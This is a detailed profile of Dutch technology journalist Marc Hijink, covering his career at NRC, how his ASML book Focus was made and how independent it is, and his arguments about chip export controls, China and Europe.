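# Marc Hijink, technology journalist at NRC and author of a book on ASML

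## Education, early jobs and work at NRC

Marc Hijink (born 1969) is a financial reporter and technology columnist at NRC, a Dutch national daily called NRC Handelsblad until 2022. His best-known work is *Focus*, a book about the Dutch machine maker ASML, published in Dutch in 2023 and in English in 2024 as *Focus: The ASML Way*. The Hijink who appears in Dutch parliamentary papers is a different person, a Socialist Party (SP) politician.

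ASML, which began as an offshoot of the electronics company Philips, makes lithography machines in Veldhoven, near Eindhoven. These machines use light to print the pattern of a chip onto a silicon wafer. Speaking to Judy Lin in *What made ASML so successful today*, Hijink compared the machine to a giant copier, which is fairly accurate. Light falls on a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip, and lenses or mirrors shrink the image and project it onto the wafer, which has a light-sensitive coating. The chip factory then etches that layer, coats the wafer again and prints the next one, dozens of times. Light of a shorter wavelength can print finer lines, which leave room for more transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while the previous generation used 193.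 Air and glass both absorb EUV, so the machines direct it with mirrors in a vacuum. The processors that train and run large AI models hold tens of billions of transistors, and chip factories rely on EUV to print their finest layers. Only ASML sells EUV machines, so a factory that wants to make such processors has to buy from it. In September 2026, *ASML weerstaat druk van beleggers, streeft niet naar maximale winst* (Monterie, 2026) still described the company as a monopolist in the most advanced chip machines, and reported that its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had told the *Financial Times* that ASML did not want to exploit that position.

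Another figure is often cited alongside ASML's monopoly and is easy to confuse with it. According to the back cover of the English paperback of Hijink's *Focus* (2025), ninety percent of the world's chips depend on an ASML machine. That figure includes chips from older and simpler machines, a market where ASML competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan. The Dutch Foundation for Literature (Letterenfonds) says on its page about the book that ASML makes those chips itself, but ASML makes no chips and sells its machines to the companies that do.

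### Before NRC

Hijink briefly describes his education and early jobs on the *about Marc Hijink* page of his book's website, Focus – the ASML Way. He studied at Radboud University in Nijmegen and took a master's degree in communications and journalism. Before joining NRC, he worked as a reporter at *De Gelderlander*, the regional daily for the Nijmegen area, and as editor-in-chief of the Dutch editions of the American technology titles *PC Magazine* and ZDNet.

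That biography gives no dates for these jobs, and their order is partly an inference. Hijink lists the editorships before *De Gelderlander*, which makes sense if he is working backwards from NRC. He is said to have started at NRC in 2006. The closest thing to confirmation is Letterenfonds' *Marc Hijink*, an undated author page that credits him with more than fifteen years of writing for the paper. That fits 2006, but also a start a few years later.

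The record of Hijink's early career is thin, but it shows that he came to the financial pages from technology journalism and had also spent some time as a general newspaper reporter. He had already run publications whose readers expected to learn how a device worked and whether it was worth the money.

### Reporter and columnist

The two roles at NRC, financial reporter and columnist, come with different freedoms. A financial reporter covers companies' results, owners and lawsuits. He can spend months on one story, but he has to base it on documents and people who were there, and give the company a chance to respond. A columnist has a regular signed column and may take a side in it. He can start from an irritating phone or a bad bill in parliament, doesn't need a news event, and doesn't have to include a response from anyone he criticizes.

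An NRC article on Nexperia from late 2025 is a good example of Hijink's reporting. Nexperia makes simple chips, is based in Nijmegen and belongs to the Chinese company Wingtech. Hijink spent eighteen months on the story, according to *NRC reconstruction* (2025) on the innovation news site IO+. He visited factories, including the plant in Dongguan in southern China, interviewed executives and policymakers, and studied documents. Some people inside Nexperia suspected that its knowledge was leaking to a separate Chinese chip factory with ties to Wingtech's founder. Hijink quoted a former employee who clearly shared the suspicion, and included the employee's admission that nobody could prove it. NRC also printed a reply from Wingtech, which denied mismanagement and said the other factory existed specifically to serve Nexperia. A columnist could have left out the admission and the reply and argued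 from the suspicion.

Hijink's column is harder to document from outside the paper. His biography and the Letterenfonds page both list it among his jobs, but neither identifies or dates any individual column.

Across the two roles, Hijink writes about more than ASML. Letterenfonds lists the semiconductor industry, technology trade wars, geopolitics, cybercrime, consumer electronics, telecommunications, social media, AI and algorithms. The first few are natural subjects for a financial desk in a country with a large chip-machine industry. The rest look more like the subjects of *PC Magazine* and ZDNet, carried over to a general newspaper. Privacy and the big American technology companies are not listed separately, although anyone who covers social media and algorithms will encounter both. Letterenfonds promotes Dutch writers abroad, and its page is meant to introduce Hijink to foreign publishers.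 The page is reasonable evidence of what he covers, but very poor evidence of how much he has written on each subject. Dated articles under his name on telecom, privacy or big tech would settle that, but they are not easy to find in public sources outside NRC.

Hijink has also discussed technology outside the chip industry. In October 2021 the science journalist Bennie Mols announced an episode of NRC's podcast *Onbehaarde Apen* ("Hairless Apes") on why the promised fully self-driving car had still not arrived. Mols and Hijink were the guests, and Lucas Brouwers was the host. The announcement appeared in *Beethovens 10e symfonie voltooid met hulp van AI* (Mols, 2021), a blog page mostly about other things. In it, Mols argues that driving safely everywhere and at all times takes far more general intelligence than many people realise, but he doesn't give Hijink's view. Hijink was therefore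 taking part in a discussion of what AI could and could not yet do a year before ChatGPT.

### From company results to chip machines

Hijink told Lin in May 2024 that before the book he had written about ASML as a financial reporter, "diving into technology" as he went. *Najaar 2026* (2026), a June catalogue from his publisher, Uitgeverij Balans, credits him with fifteen years of writing on the chip industry, which means he began around 2011. If the 2006 date for NRC is right, he had been at the paper for about five years by then.

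It is easy to see how one subject led to the other, because ASML's finances make little sense without its engineering. Several things Hijink explained to Lin show this. In its early years the company came close to collapse every few years, whenever the chip industry went into a slump, yet it spent far more on research than its competitors. The spending pays for machines several generations ahead, but a reader who doesn't know that will see only a large cost at a bad time in the annual accounts.

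ASML has only five or six customers that really matter, by Hijink's count, and it sells them machines that do not fully work yet. At the time of the interview, it was already shipping High-NA, the newest generation of EUV machine, while still working with the buyers to get it running. Hijink said it was financially "somewhat crazy" to pay so much for a machine that might never work. His explanation was that the arrangement ties ASML and its customers together, and that ASML has become better at it with practice.

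ASML's growth also depends on its suppliers. About 80 percent of a lithography machine comes from other companies, Hijink told Lin, among them the German optics maker Zeiss and the Dutch manufacturer VDL. If ASML is to double in size, its suppliers have to double too, so investors who ask about next year's sales soon have to ask about mirrors made in a German village. In September 2026, on NPO Radio 1's *Hoe belangrijk is ASML voor Nederland?*, he put the number of companies involved at a few hundred. He compared ASML's role in making such a complicated machine to directing the building of a cathedral, with its masons and sculptors.

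Hijink often makes comparisons like this, probably a habit from writing columns. He compares a site in Taiwan where ASML cleans the mirrors of its EUV machines to a car wash. At Zeiss in Oberkochen he saw the vacuum vessels, each several metres high, in which the company measures those mirrors, and he described them to Lin as submarines cut in half. He also told Lin that the mirrors are so flat that a laser beam bounced off one could hit a golf ball on the moon. "Smooth" would be more accurate, since many of the mirrors are curved, but the comparison still shows newspaper readers how little error the machine can tolerate.

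Around 2020, ASML became news beyond the financial pages. The pandemic caused a worldwide chip shortage just as tension between the United States and China was rising, and Hijink recalls that ASML was on every front page. He asked the company to let him follow it behind the scenes, and the year that followed led to a long article for NRC and then the idea for *Focus*. He has stayed at the paper since. NPO Radio 1 introduced him on 12 September 2026 as an NRC journalist just back from a research trip to China, and Uitgeverij Balans has announced his second book, *In control*, about Nexperia, for January 2027.

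## How the ASML book was made and how independent it is

### From request to book

In *The Inside Story of ASML's Focus and Business Strategy With Marc Hijink*, an interview with the Taiwanese broadcaster TaiwanPlus, Hijink recalled that ASML's leaders thought about his request for a while before agreeing, because letting a reporter in was a leap of faith for them. The sudden attention also gave them a chance to tell people what drove the company and what problems its engineers were facing. Hijink called it "a lucky shot".

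Hijink began following ASML from the inside in 2021, according to the review of *Focus* in Computable, a Dutch IT trade publication. The first year led to a long NRC article, probably published in 2022, though he gave Lin neither its title nor its date. A book publisher then asked him whether the material could become a book, and he went back to ASML with a second request.

The second agreement matters more for the book's independence. Until then Hijink had mostly been watching. Now he asked ASML to let him gather "third or even fourth sources" as well, so that he could verify what its own people told him, and ASML agreed. A reporter doesn't need a company's permission to call its critics, but he presumably asked because suppliers, customers and former employees of a secretive company are likely to talk more freely if they know the company doesn't mind. In 2023 he took leave from the paper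 to finish the research and write.

Computable reported in its interview with Hijink that the book is based on about 300 conversations and on-site reports over more than ten years. Many of those must date from his ordinary work for NRC, long before ASML gave him behind-the-scenes access, so 300 is not the number of interviews the company allowed. Computable also reported that he spent more than three years behind the scenes. The book came out in October 2023, so that figure is possible only if it is counted from the pandemic in 2020. If he started in 2021, as the review says, he had less than three years.

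For the book, Hijink travelled to Asia and the United States, interviewed ASML's pioneers and current managers, and spoke to politicians in Brussels, Washington and The Hague about export controls, the government rules on which machines ASML may sell to which countries. He told Lin that he had been in the clean rooms and boardrooms and had met the leadership several times.

### Access without a commission

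*Focus* is independent reporting with company access, which means the company lets a reporter visit its sites, follow its work and interview its staff, but doesn't pay for the result. The reporter decides what to print and looks for sources the company did not supply.

A commissioned company history can look similar because its writer also gets tours and interviews, but the company pays for the text and can cut what it dislikes. ASML has also told its own story, in *Reflect & Imagine 20 Years of ASML by ASML*. That book and *Focus* are both on the recommended bookshelf in TechInsights' industry newsletter, *The Chip Insider*, but readers should expect rather different things from them.

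At the other extreme, reporters can investigate a company without its help. Baazil and Koc (2025), who covered ASML for Bloomberg News, state in their later book, *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld* ("The most important machine in the world"), that ASML did not cooperate and does not endorse the result. They spoke to more than a hundred people in the governments and companies involved, nearly all on background, meaning that the reporters know who the sources are but do not name them. They reached some ASML employees without going through the company. In an interview that a press officer would be unlikely to arrange, they learned that ASML employees had told Dutch officials that the machines in Taiwan could be shut down remotely if China invaded.

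Readers of this kind of reporting have to trust sources whom they cannot identify and whose motives they cannot judge. Hijink's access to ASML, by contrast, let him watch named people at work over a long period and describe how they behaved, but he depended on the company for much of what he saw.

### The case for independence

The argument for the independence of *Focus* is that ASML paid nothing, a Dutch journalism fund supported the work, ASML did not interfere with the text, and Hijink checked what he heard with other sources. If all of this is true, the book is Hijink's own, though three years of good treatment could still have affected his judgement.

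Hijink told Computable that ASML had not contributed any money. Focus – the ASML Way, the book's website, carries the same assurance. Both statements come from the author's side, so neither independently confirms the other, but there is no particular reason to doubt them. Hijink had a newspaper job and a commercial publisher, and a secret payment would have been a serious risk to his career. ASML did contribute its employees' time, helped set up conversations and made sure he could look inside laboratories.

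Only the grant is documented by a source Hijink doesn't control. Fonds BJP's *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024), the annual report of a Dutch fund for special journalistic projects, lists a €7,570 grant to Hijink for a book and an article with the working title "ASML and the growth explosion of the chip industry". A group of well-known journalists set up the fund in 1990 as a private initiative, according to NIAS's *Fonds Bijzondere Journalistieke Projecten*, and the Dutch ministry of education and culture supports it.

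The grant was modest compared with others on the same list, some of which exceeded €20,000. It came in 2023, when Hijink had already been following ASML for well over a year. The fund requires publishers to contribute, so Balans must have paid a share. The award was made under the fund's scheme for investigative journalism, which covers work that uncovers, checks or flags something. A friendly company portrait would have fitted more naturally in its other scheme, for background and narrative journalism, where the fund lists doubts about neutrality and journalistic distance among its common reasons for rejecting proposals. People with experience of journalism thought Hijink's proposal worth supporting, but their approval of a plan is weak evidence about the finished book.

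Some of the fund's money comes from the Dutch state, which has a strong interest in ASML's affairs and appears in the book. This could be another objection to the book's independence, but the sum is too small to be much of a worry, and Hijink is unlikely to have written the Mapper story below to please the government.

The claim that ASML did not interfere is harder to test. Hijink told Lin that the company never interfered in what he could write, and he told Computable that its people were not meddlesome. He is in a position to know, but he also has an interest in saying so. In these interviews he describes the agreement only in outline and does not say whether ASML could read the manuscript for factual errors or whether interviewees could check their quotations. Either arrangement would be compatible with independence, but readers would want to know about it.

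A company can also influence a book without touching the text. It can choose which engineers the reporter meets, and a reporter who spends years among likeable and brilliant people may start to see things as they do. Hijink spoke to Computable of a certain bond of trust, and told Lin that he was still grateful for the opportunity. He also kept covering ASML for NRC after the book, so he had reason to stay on speaking terms with the company. None of this shows that he held anything back, but it means that his own assurances cannot settle how independent the book is. Its contents are better evidence.

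Parts of the book are unflattering to ASML. According to Menno Tamminga (2023), in *ASML. Het mirakel in Veldhoven dat Brabant ontwricht*, it portrays Martin van den Brink, then ASML's technology chief, as a man who flew into rages and sowed confusion. So many managers copied him that ASML had an abbreviation for it, BIG, from the Dutch for "Brink imitation behaviour". Hijink also quotes an anonymous member of the supervisory board, which oversees the executives, on the micromanagement and deadline stress at the company. He includes Van den Brink's reply that he controls himself better than he used to.

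This is good evidence that Hijink didn't write to order. It is weaker evidence that he kept his distance from ASML, because a genius's temper makes a company more interesting and does it little harm. The same could be said of the failed warehouse he describes, which is embarrassing but also rather endearing. A better test is whether he printed facts that ASML had chosen to leave out of its own public account. He clearly did so in two cases, which also show how he used other sources.

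### Mapper and Huawei

Mapper was a company in Delft that developed an alternative to ASML's way of making chips. Its machines wrote the pattern onto the wafer with beams of electrons. ASML had concluded around the turn of the century that this would always be too slow for mass production. But the method could give every chip a unique pattern, which is useful for security, and this apparently interested the American military.

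Mapper went bankrupt on 28 December 2018. A month later, ASML (2019) announced that it was buying Mapper's intellectual property and offered jobs to the technical staff. It expressed respect for Mapper's experts and spoke of keeping innovation in the Netherlands, but did not mention any government.

NRC later published a reconstruction of the events before the sale, which Paul van Gerven summarised for the trade magazine Bits&Chips in *Pentagon pushed for ASML's acquisition of Mapper*. The American military had first worked with a contractor to save Mapper, but the plan failed and the technology came up for sale. Mapper had earlier approached potential investors in China, so a Chinese buyer was a real possibility. The Pentagon urged the Dutch government to step in, and Mona Keijzer, the state secretary for economic affairs, turned to ASML, which outbid the other parties.

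The reconstruction explains why ASML bought Mapper, which ASML's announcement did not. A week before the purchase, its chief executive, Peter Wennink, told Bits&Chips that the market for Mapper's technology was tiny, perhaps one machine a year. He did not mention that Keijzer had visited him a few weeks earlier to ask him to buy Mapper.

When Computable asked Hijink for the biggest revelation in *Focus*, he named this one. He summarized it as ASML buying Mapper under pressure from the Pentagon. More precisely, the Americans pressed the Dutch government, which then went to ASML. The disclosure shows that Hijink was willing to print what Wennink had kept quiet. But it is only a moderate test of his independence, because ASML comes out of the story as the company that kept sensitive technology in Western hands, while the Pentagon, which had nearly let it go, looks worse.

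The Huawei case was more awkward for ASML. In February 2023 the company disclosed that a former employee in China had stolen data about its technology and that this might have broken export controls, the Hong Kong newspaper SCMP reported. ASML did not say where the person had gone next. In October 2023 NRC reported that the person had worked for some time in 2022 at the Chinese technology company Huawei, which was already on an American list of companies not supposed to receive advanced chip technology.

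ASML left this out of its annual report and would not confirm it to NRC. The paper confirmed it through several sources inside and outside the company, according to Computable's Belgian site, and Hijink told Computable that he had found it out himself. The case illustrates the fourth premise. Bloomberg's *Ex-ASML Staff Accused of Theft Went to Work for Huawei, NRC Says* (2023) pointed out that the sources were anonymous, and ASML declined to comment to Bloomberg too, so outsiders cannot fully check the claim.

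A later account by Baazil and Koc gives it some support. They also write of a Chinese employee who took confidential data and then went to work for Huawei. But they place the theft at ASML's headquarters, while Bloomberg had described the person as based in China, so they may be describing the same case loosely, or a different one.

Wennink said the stolen information was limited and of little use by itself, and Hijink relayed ASML's view that loose pieces of information are not enough to build a working machine. ASML had an interest in saying this, but it is probably true, because the machines are so complicated.

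Hijink told Computable that people at ASML did not mind having a mirror held up to them, but were "of course not necessarily happy" when he covered matters like a Chinese hack of the company in 2015. He knew ASML was touchy about this subject. When the Dutch financial daily *Het Financieele Dagblad* described another theft of ASML's secrets as Chinese espionage in April 2019, the company publicly objected the same day, insisting that a handful of its own employees in Silicon Valley had robbed it and that there was no national conspiracy (ASML, 2019).

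The Huawei report is the strongest evidence that *Focus* is independent in the sense that matters most, because the information was published even though ASML wanted to keep it quiet. But two disclosures cannot show what Hijink never heard about, and a reporter who relies on a company for access will probably miss some things that a hostile one would find. That is a reason to read *Focus* alongside Baazil and Koc, whose sources had different interests.

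### Editions and reception

Balans published the Dutch edition, *Focus. De wereld van ASML*, at the end of October 2023. It has forty short chapters and 320 pages. Mark Whittle's English translation, *Focus: The ASML Way*, followed on 11 April 2024 and has 344 pages, according to the Dutch bookseller Bol. A third, updated English edition came out in November 2025, according to the bookselling site AbeBooks.

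Updates were probably unavoidable. Hijink had warned in the first edition that the United States might restrict ASML's exports further, and it did so the month the book appeared.

Computable recommended the book to anyone interested in chip machines or the international technology business, and praised Hijink for explaining very complicated processes in plain language with clear illustrations. Tamminga found its picture of ASML's growth and growing pains fascinating, then spent much of his article on his own views about American policy. Neither reviewer made a substantial criticism or asked how access to the company might have shaped the book, so their approval is better evidence of its readability than of its independence.

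Focus – the ASML Way's *Reviews* has a longer and warmer selection of praise, including quotes from *de Volkskrant*, *Het Financieele Dagblad*, the jury of a 2024 management book award and Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, a well-known history of the chip industry. These are respectable names, but an author has no reason to print their reservations on his own website. The website also quotes Tamminga, describing him as an economics columnist. It leaves out that Hijink is a former colleague of his, which Tamminga told readers up front in the original article.

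## What Hijink argues about ASML, chips, China and AI

Since the English edition of *Focus* came out, Hijink has also been explaining ASML and the chip war to foreign audiences, alongside his newspaper job. In late November 2025, Invisible Machines' podcast page *Marc Hijink, author of Focus* (2025) still introduced him in both his NRC roles. Within a week he was discussing Nexperia with the economist Alicia García-Herrero on *Inside the Nexperia crisis* (2025), a podcast from the Brussels think tank Bruegel. In 2026 he travelled to China to research the competitors of Dutch technology companies.

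The NRC article on Nexperia is Hijink's best-documented work for the paper in this period, and the events it covers are relevant to much of what he says about ASML. Nexperia made wafers in Hamburg and sent them to Dongguan for cutting and packaging. In the autumn of 2025, the United States was preparing to extend its export bans to the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese firms. Dutch officials also feared that money and knowledge were leaving Nexperia for China. According to IO+'s summary of the article, a Dutch minister then invoked a 1952 emergency law, and a Dutch court suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, at almost the same time. China responded with an export ban that kept the packaged chips in the country, and carmakers around the world ran short. Hijink describes how Donald Trump and Xi Jinping ended up discussing some of the cheapest chips made.

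### Focus and its cost

The title of Hijink's book has several meanings. The machine's light has to be extremely sharp, and ASML concentrates on a single product and plans its research ten to fifteen years ahead. Hijink called it "a one-trick pony" when he spoke to Lin. The title also refers to ASML's choice of customers. He told Computable that the company deliberately sought out somewhat smaller Asian chipmakers that were willing to tune its unfinished machines in a trial setting. By his account, this put Asia more than five years ahead of its American competitors. Samsung and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, were using EUV for mass production in 2018, while Intel was only starting to do so in 2023.

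This is a plausible account of how ASML won, but it probably gives focus too much credit. Hijink himself told Lin that the company was lucky to survive its early crises. Mapper also relied entirely on one kind of machine and went bankrupt, so focus may have been necessary for ASML's success but wasn't sufficient. We can't tell from the history of one surviving company how much of its success was luck.

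Hijink argues that ASML forgets practical matters because its attention is always on the technology and the distant future. He gave Computable this explanation for why ASML mishandled a new distribution centre and the business software meant to track its stock in 2021, which had surprised him too. He said overconfidence might also have played a part. He added that Van den Brink, the technology chief, was so absorbed in his work that he often left phones, laptops and passports behind. In an interview that TaiwanPlus published as an AI-generated summary checked by its editors, Hijink said that ASML's engineers crave very hard problems and tend to forget logistics, personnel and security because these are less interesting.

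The warehouse alone is weak evidence for this, because many companies with no particular focus have botched new business software. ASML's handling of its own inventions is a better example. Hijink told Computable that ASML had inherited few patents from Philips and hardly protected its intellectual property in the early years, until its competitor Nikon took advantage and sued. ASML then applied for far more patents and had about 16,000 by 2023. It had neglected to protect its inventions, even though they were close to the centre of its business, apparently because the work was legal and not technical.

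Hijink described ASML to Lin as a "collective brain", where staff are expected to point out mistakes, even the leadership's, because a machine with hundreds of thousands of parts will not run until somebody has found the errors. He warned that this would be harder to keep up as the company doubled in size. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, largely confirmed this in December 2025, when he told van Gerven (2025), in *ASML CEO Fouquet*, that fast growth had burdened engineers with red tape and was stifling innovation. The following month ASML reported record annual sales of €32.7 billion and said it was cutting 1,700 management jobs, according to NL Times' *Christophe Fouquet* page. The obvious cure for neglected warehouses is more managers and procedures, which would add to the bureaucracy Fouquet wanted to reduce.

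Calling ASML a "one-trick pony" also needs a small qualification. In 2025 ASML shipped its first machine for 3D integration, which means stacking and joining parts of chips instead of only shrinking them. Van Gerven (2025) points out in *Cost pressure in 3D integration opens door for ASML's precision play* that this took the company beyond its traditional business. But the new machine still prints patterns with light, so it is close to what ASML already did.

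### A European company

Hijink argues in *Focus*, as he told Lin, that ASML has outgrown the Netherlands and that people should regard it as a European company. European funds helped pay for the development of EUV, and many of ASML's suppliers are in Germany and France. He also argues that a small country has trouble defending such an important company against the United States and China, while Europe as a whole is a superpower.

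He also named the main obstacle, which is that export controls are "all determined locally". The Dutch government decides which licences ASML gets, so the United States needs to persuade only one government. A joint European decision would be harder to force, but it would also be slower and might not be friendlier to ASML, since most member states would lose little if the company sold less to China.

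Hijink said on NPO Radio 1 in September 2026 that ASML gives the Netherlands a great deal of influence in the world. If Brussels decided on the licences, much of that influence would presumably move there. This helps explain why a Dutch government might agree with his thesis and still not act on it.

Project Beethoven is a €2.5 billion investment by the Dutch state, the province and the region, meant to keep ASML in the Eindhoven area. In 2024 Hijink told Lin that ASML needed roads, technical talent and housing to double in size, and that the Netherlands was struggling to absorb the growth. Two years later, as building began on the new ASML campus, he said more bluntly that Wennink, then chief executive, had to threaten to leave to get the deal, or at least subtly let it be known that Singapore and Korea would welcome the company. Hijink said that politicians in The Hague did not understand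 the chip industry well, although American pressure had recently taught them something about it.

Hijink defended Wennink's lobbying by saying that Wennink also spoke for ASML's suppliers. In the same interview, he put Dutch economic growth for the coming year at 1.4 percent and said that ASML and its ecosystem accounted for about a fifth of that growth. Without them, growth would be roughly 1.1 percent. This large contribution from one industry leaves the country exposed to a business that Hijink describes as prone to slumps.

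His thesis suits ASML, which he told Lin was trying to turn its political problems into a European matter. Its leaders have since made that case openly. In *ASML's boss has a warning for Europe* (2025), Fouquet said that Europe must "decide for itself what it wants". In May 2026 he and the heads of six other technology companies used newspapers in eight countries to call for swift action across Europe (ASML, 2026). Nieuws.nl's *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML* (2026) reports that Wennink complained in November 2026 that Europe should have protected ASML better against American political interference. None of these executives is disinterested, but their complaints suggest that Europe has not yet done what Hijink recommends.

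The Nexperia affair supports Hijink's thesis better, because a Dutch minister acted under a Dutch law and carmakers elsewhere in Europe suffered the consequences. IO+ drew its own conclusion that Europe has to coordinate such decisions, which fits Hijink's argument well. There has been some movement towards coordination. According to Bits&Chips' *Dutch minister pushes back on US bid to tighten China chip controls*, the Dutch government waited for the EU before joining an American-led chip alliance.

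Under a fully European licensing policy, ASML would still be subject to American rules on American technology, because it makes light sources for its machines in San Diego.

### The Switzerland of semiconductors

ASML grew after the Cold War, when export rules were relaxed, and Hijink told Lin that it had traditionally regarded politics as a fuss. It can no longer do that. He told TaiwanPlus that the Netherlands and Taiwan are both caught between two superpowers they also trade with, and that ASML and TSMC "both feel the responsibility to be the Switzerland of semiconductors". He meant that they have to stay neutral and cannot give one customer an advantage that they withhold from others.

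That is a good description of what a monopolist's customers want from it. TSMC would be unlikely to share its plans with ASML if it suspected the company of favouring Samsung. ASML can largely choose to treat its customers fairly, but its neutrality between countries depends on what governments let it sell, because ASML, unlike Switzerland, doesn't make its own laws. Hijink was describing how the two companies see their duty, and he may well be right, but they may not be able to carry it out.

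China has no access to EUV machines, and from the start of 2024 ASML could no longer ship two of its more advanced older models there either, as TechSpot reported. Wennink said he had lobbied against excessive export controls but had also pushed back when China infringed ASML's intellectual property. He said some people in Washington may have thought he was a friend of China. He also spoke of obligations to long-standing Chinese staff and customers. This is ASML's own case for neutrality, and it relies more on loyalty than Hijink's does.

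Selling to everyone the law allows can also make ASML look bad. Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China* reported that the Dutch current affairs programme *Nieuwsuur* had found that ASML sold a chip-machine component to a Chinese military research institute in 2024. The Dutch government replied that not every component needs a licence. According to a memo from the Dutch foreign ministry (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2026), a Dutch member of parliament asked in June 2026 about a more serious American accusation, that ASML had sold EUV technology to China. DutchNews (2026) reported that ASML denied that an advanced machine had reached the country.

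The American MATCH Act, short for Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (TechInsights), would leave even less room. Engineers Online's *Amerikaanse chipwet kan doorwerken in ASML-toeleverketen* (2026) reported on 1 December that the bill could restrict deliveries of certain machines to China and maintenance of machines ASML had already sold. It was still a proposal, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, wanted to stop it. His government had already opposed the bill by May, according to IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026).

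Hijink told Lin that ASML's staff call the machines their babies, because they need attention around the clock and will malfunction without it. A ban on servicing could therefore slowly disable factories that China has already paid for, which is much more hostile than refusing a new order. ASML does not seem to expect a financial disaster in the short run. According to NL Times' *ASML reports €2.8 bil. profit in Q1* (2026), Fouquet said in April that the company's 2026 sales forecast of €36 billion to €40 billion was wide enough to cover the possible outcomes of export-control talks.

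Nexperia is the strongest evidence against neutrality as a strategy, and much of it comes from Hijink's reporting. Zhang complained to him that Americans called the company Chinese while the Chinese called it Dutch. ASML has some protection because it is far harder to replace than Nexperia, but only as long as nobody else can make its machines.

### What China can and cannot copy

On NPO Radio 1, Hijink said that China would love to have a company like ASML but that ASML's machines are difficult to copy. China has already copied other machines that chip factories need, he said, and its government is pushing factories to use the local versions because it wants to stop depending on Western technology. The Netherlands has a strong position as long as China depends on ASML.

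He thinks a rival could take a machine apart but would struggle to reproduce how ASML and the firms around it work together, mainly because they trust each other and share long-term goals. He had made a similar argument in March 2025 on a podcast about China and technology. According to Perspectives with Wenchi Yu's *Ep. 8 Marc Hijink Discusses ASML, EUV, and the Geopolitical Competition* (2025), he called ASML the "oven of the bakery", attributed its success to its culture, and estimated that China would need ten to fifteen years to catch up, which would be between about 2035 and 2040. The summary gives no calculation behind the estimate, so it is best taken as an informed guess.

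News since then has been mixed. AIChief's *ASML CEO Christophe Fouquet* mentions reports that former ASML engineers in China have partly reverse-engineered EUV. In October 2026 a Chinese startup presented a prototype 15-watt EUV light source, according to a headline in Bits&Chips. The light sources in ASML's production machines deliver hundreds of watts, and a machine needs other parts too, including the mirrors from Oberkochen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI and its hardware, expects that China's own advanced lithography machines probably won't arrive until after 2030. That forecast supports Hijink's claim that copying is hard, but not his specific dates, since it would also fit an arrival in 2032.

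Huawei has a plan that doesn't require copying ASML's best machine. In May 2026 its chip chief, He Tingbo, said the company would make 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031 without EUV, as Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) reported. "1.4-nanometre" is now more the name of a generation of chips than a measurement. TSMC plans to mass-produce its version in 2028. Huawei's method, LogicFolding, stacks layers of transistors so that the same area holds more of them without finer printing. Huawei also wants to cut the time data spends moving around the chip and between chips.

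Stacking gets around part of the problem, but Huawei's competitors can stack chips too. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the plan a breakthrough for Huawei but no threat to TSMC, which had been stacking chips for almost ten years, according to Inside Retail. According to Epoch AI, the best process that Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, has in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, against roughly 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Nvidia is expected to start stacking in 2028 on an even denser process, which would give it nearly four times the density of Huawei's AI chips. Huawei's first AI chip to use LogicFolding is not due until 2030.

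Huawei's plan does not refute Hijink and looks unlikely to make EUV unnecessary for the best AI chips this decade, but it does show a gap in his argument. The Dutch position depends on China needing ASML's machines as well as failing to copy them. A good enough way to make advanced chips without EUV would weaken that position even if no other company ever built an EUV machine. Lithography also isn't China's only bottleneck. Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor, is the biggest near-term limit on Huawei's output of AI chips.

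The workaround also depends partly on ASML. SMIC has to print every layer it stacks, and it uses the older kind of lithography machine, which ASML has sold to China in large numbers. This is a good reason to expect the US to keep shifting its attention from EUV to older machines and their maintenance.

### AI inside ASML, and AI policy

Hijink has said less about AI than about the machines behind it. His most specific remarks on AI, in the TaiwanPlus interview, are about how ASML uses it. Lithography machines produce huge amounts of measurement data, and better measurements allow more accurate printing. He said ASML has been switching to graphics processors like Nvidia's because AI models can find patterns in the data and use them to make better predictions. ASML therefore uses its own customers' products. *ASML sees AI influencing every stage* (Vels, 2026) reported that by June 2026 Fouquet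 was describing a much wider use of AI, across the company's whole value chain.

In the same interview Hijink recalled that Van den Brink sometimes called AI "Voodoo Software", because it makes decisions in a spooky way that is very hard to analyse afterwards. Van den Brink, an engineer, trusted the human approach more but accepted that AI could do some things faster. Hijink did not say whether he agreed, but he commented that behind a conversation with ChatGPT "there's a world created by humans".

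The chapter list of the Invisible Machines episode includes ASML's link with the French AI company Mistral, AI agents and how people adapt to AI, so Hijink has discussed AI more broadly. But public statements by him on AI safety or regulation are hard to find, and his views on export controls don't show what he thinks about either, because he discusses those controls in terms of trade and sovereignty.

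Others in the Netherlands have connected ASML's exports with AI's risks. In 2026 Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten argued in *de Volkskrant* that ASML should sell its most advanced machines only to organisations that respect the rule of law and develop AI safely and under democratic control. Their main target was Elon Musk's planned chip venture, Terafab. Van Gerven (2026) replied in *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports* that only international agreements could meaningfully limit AI.
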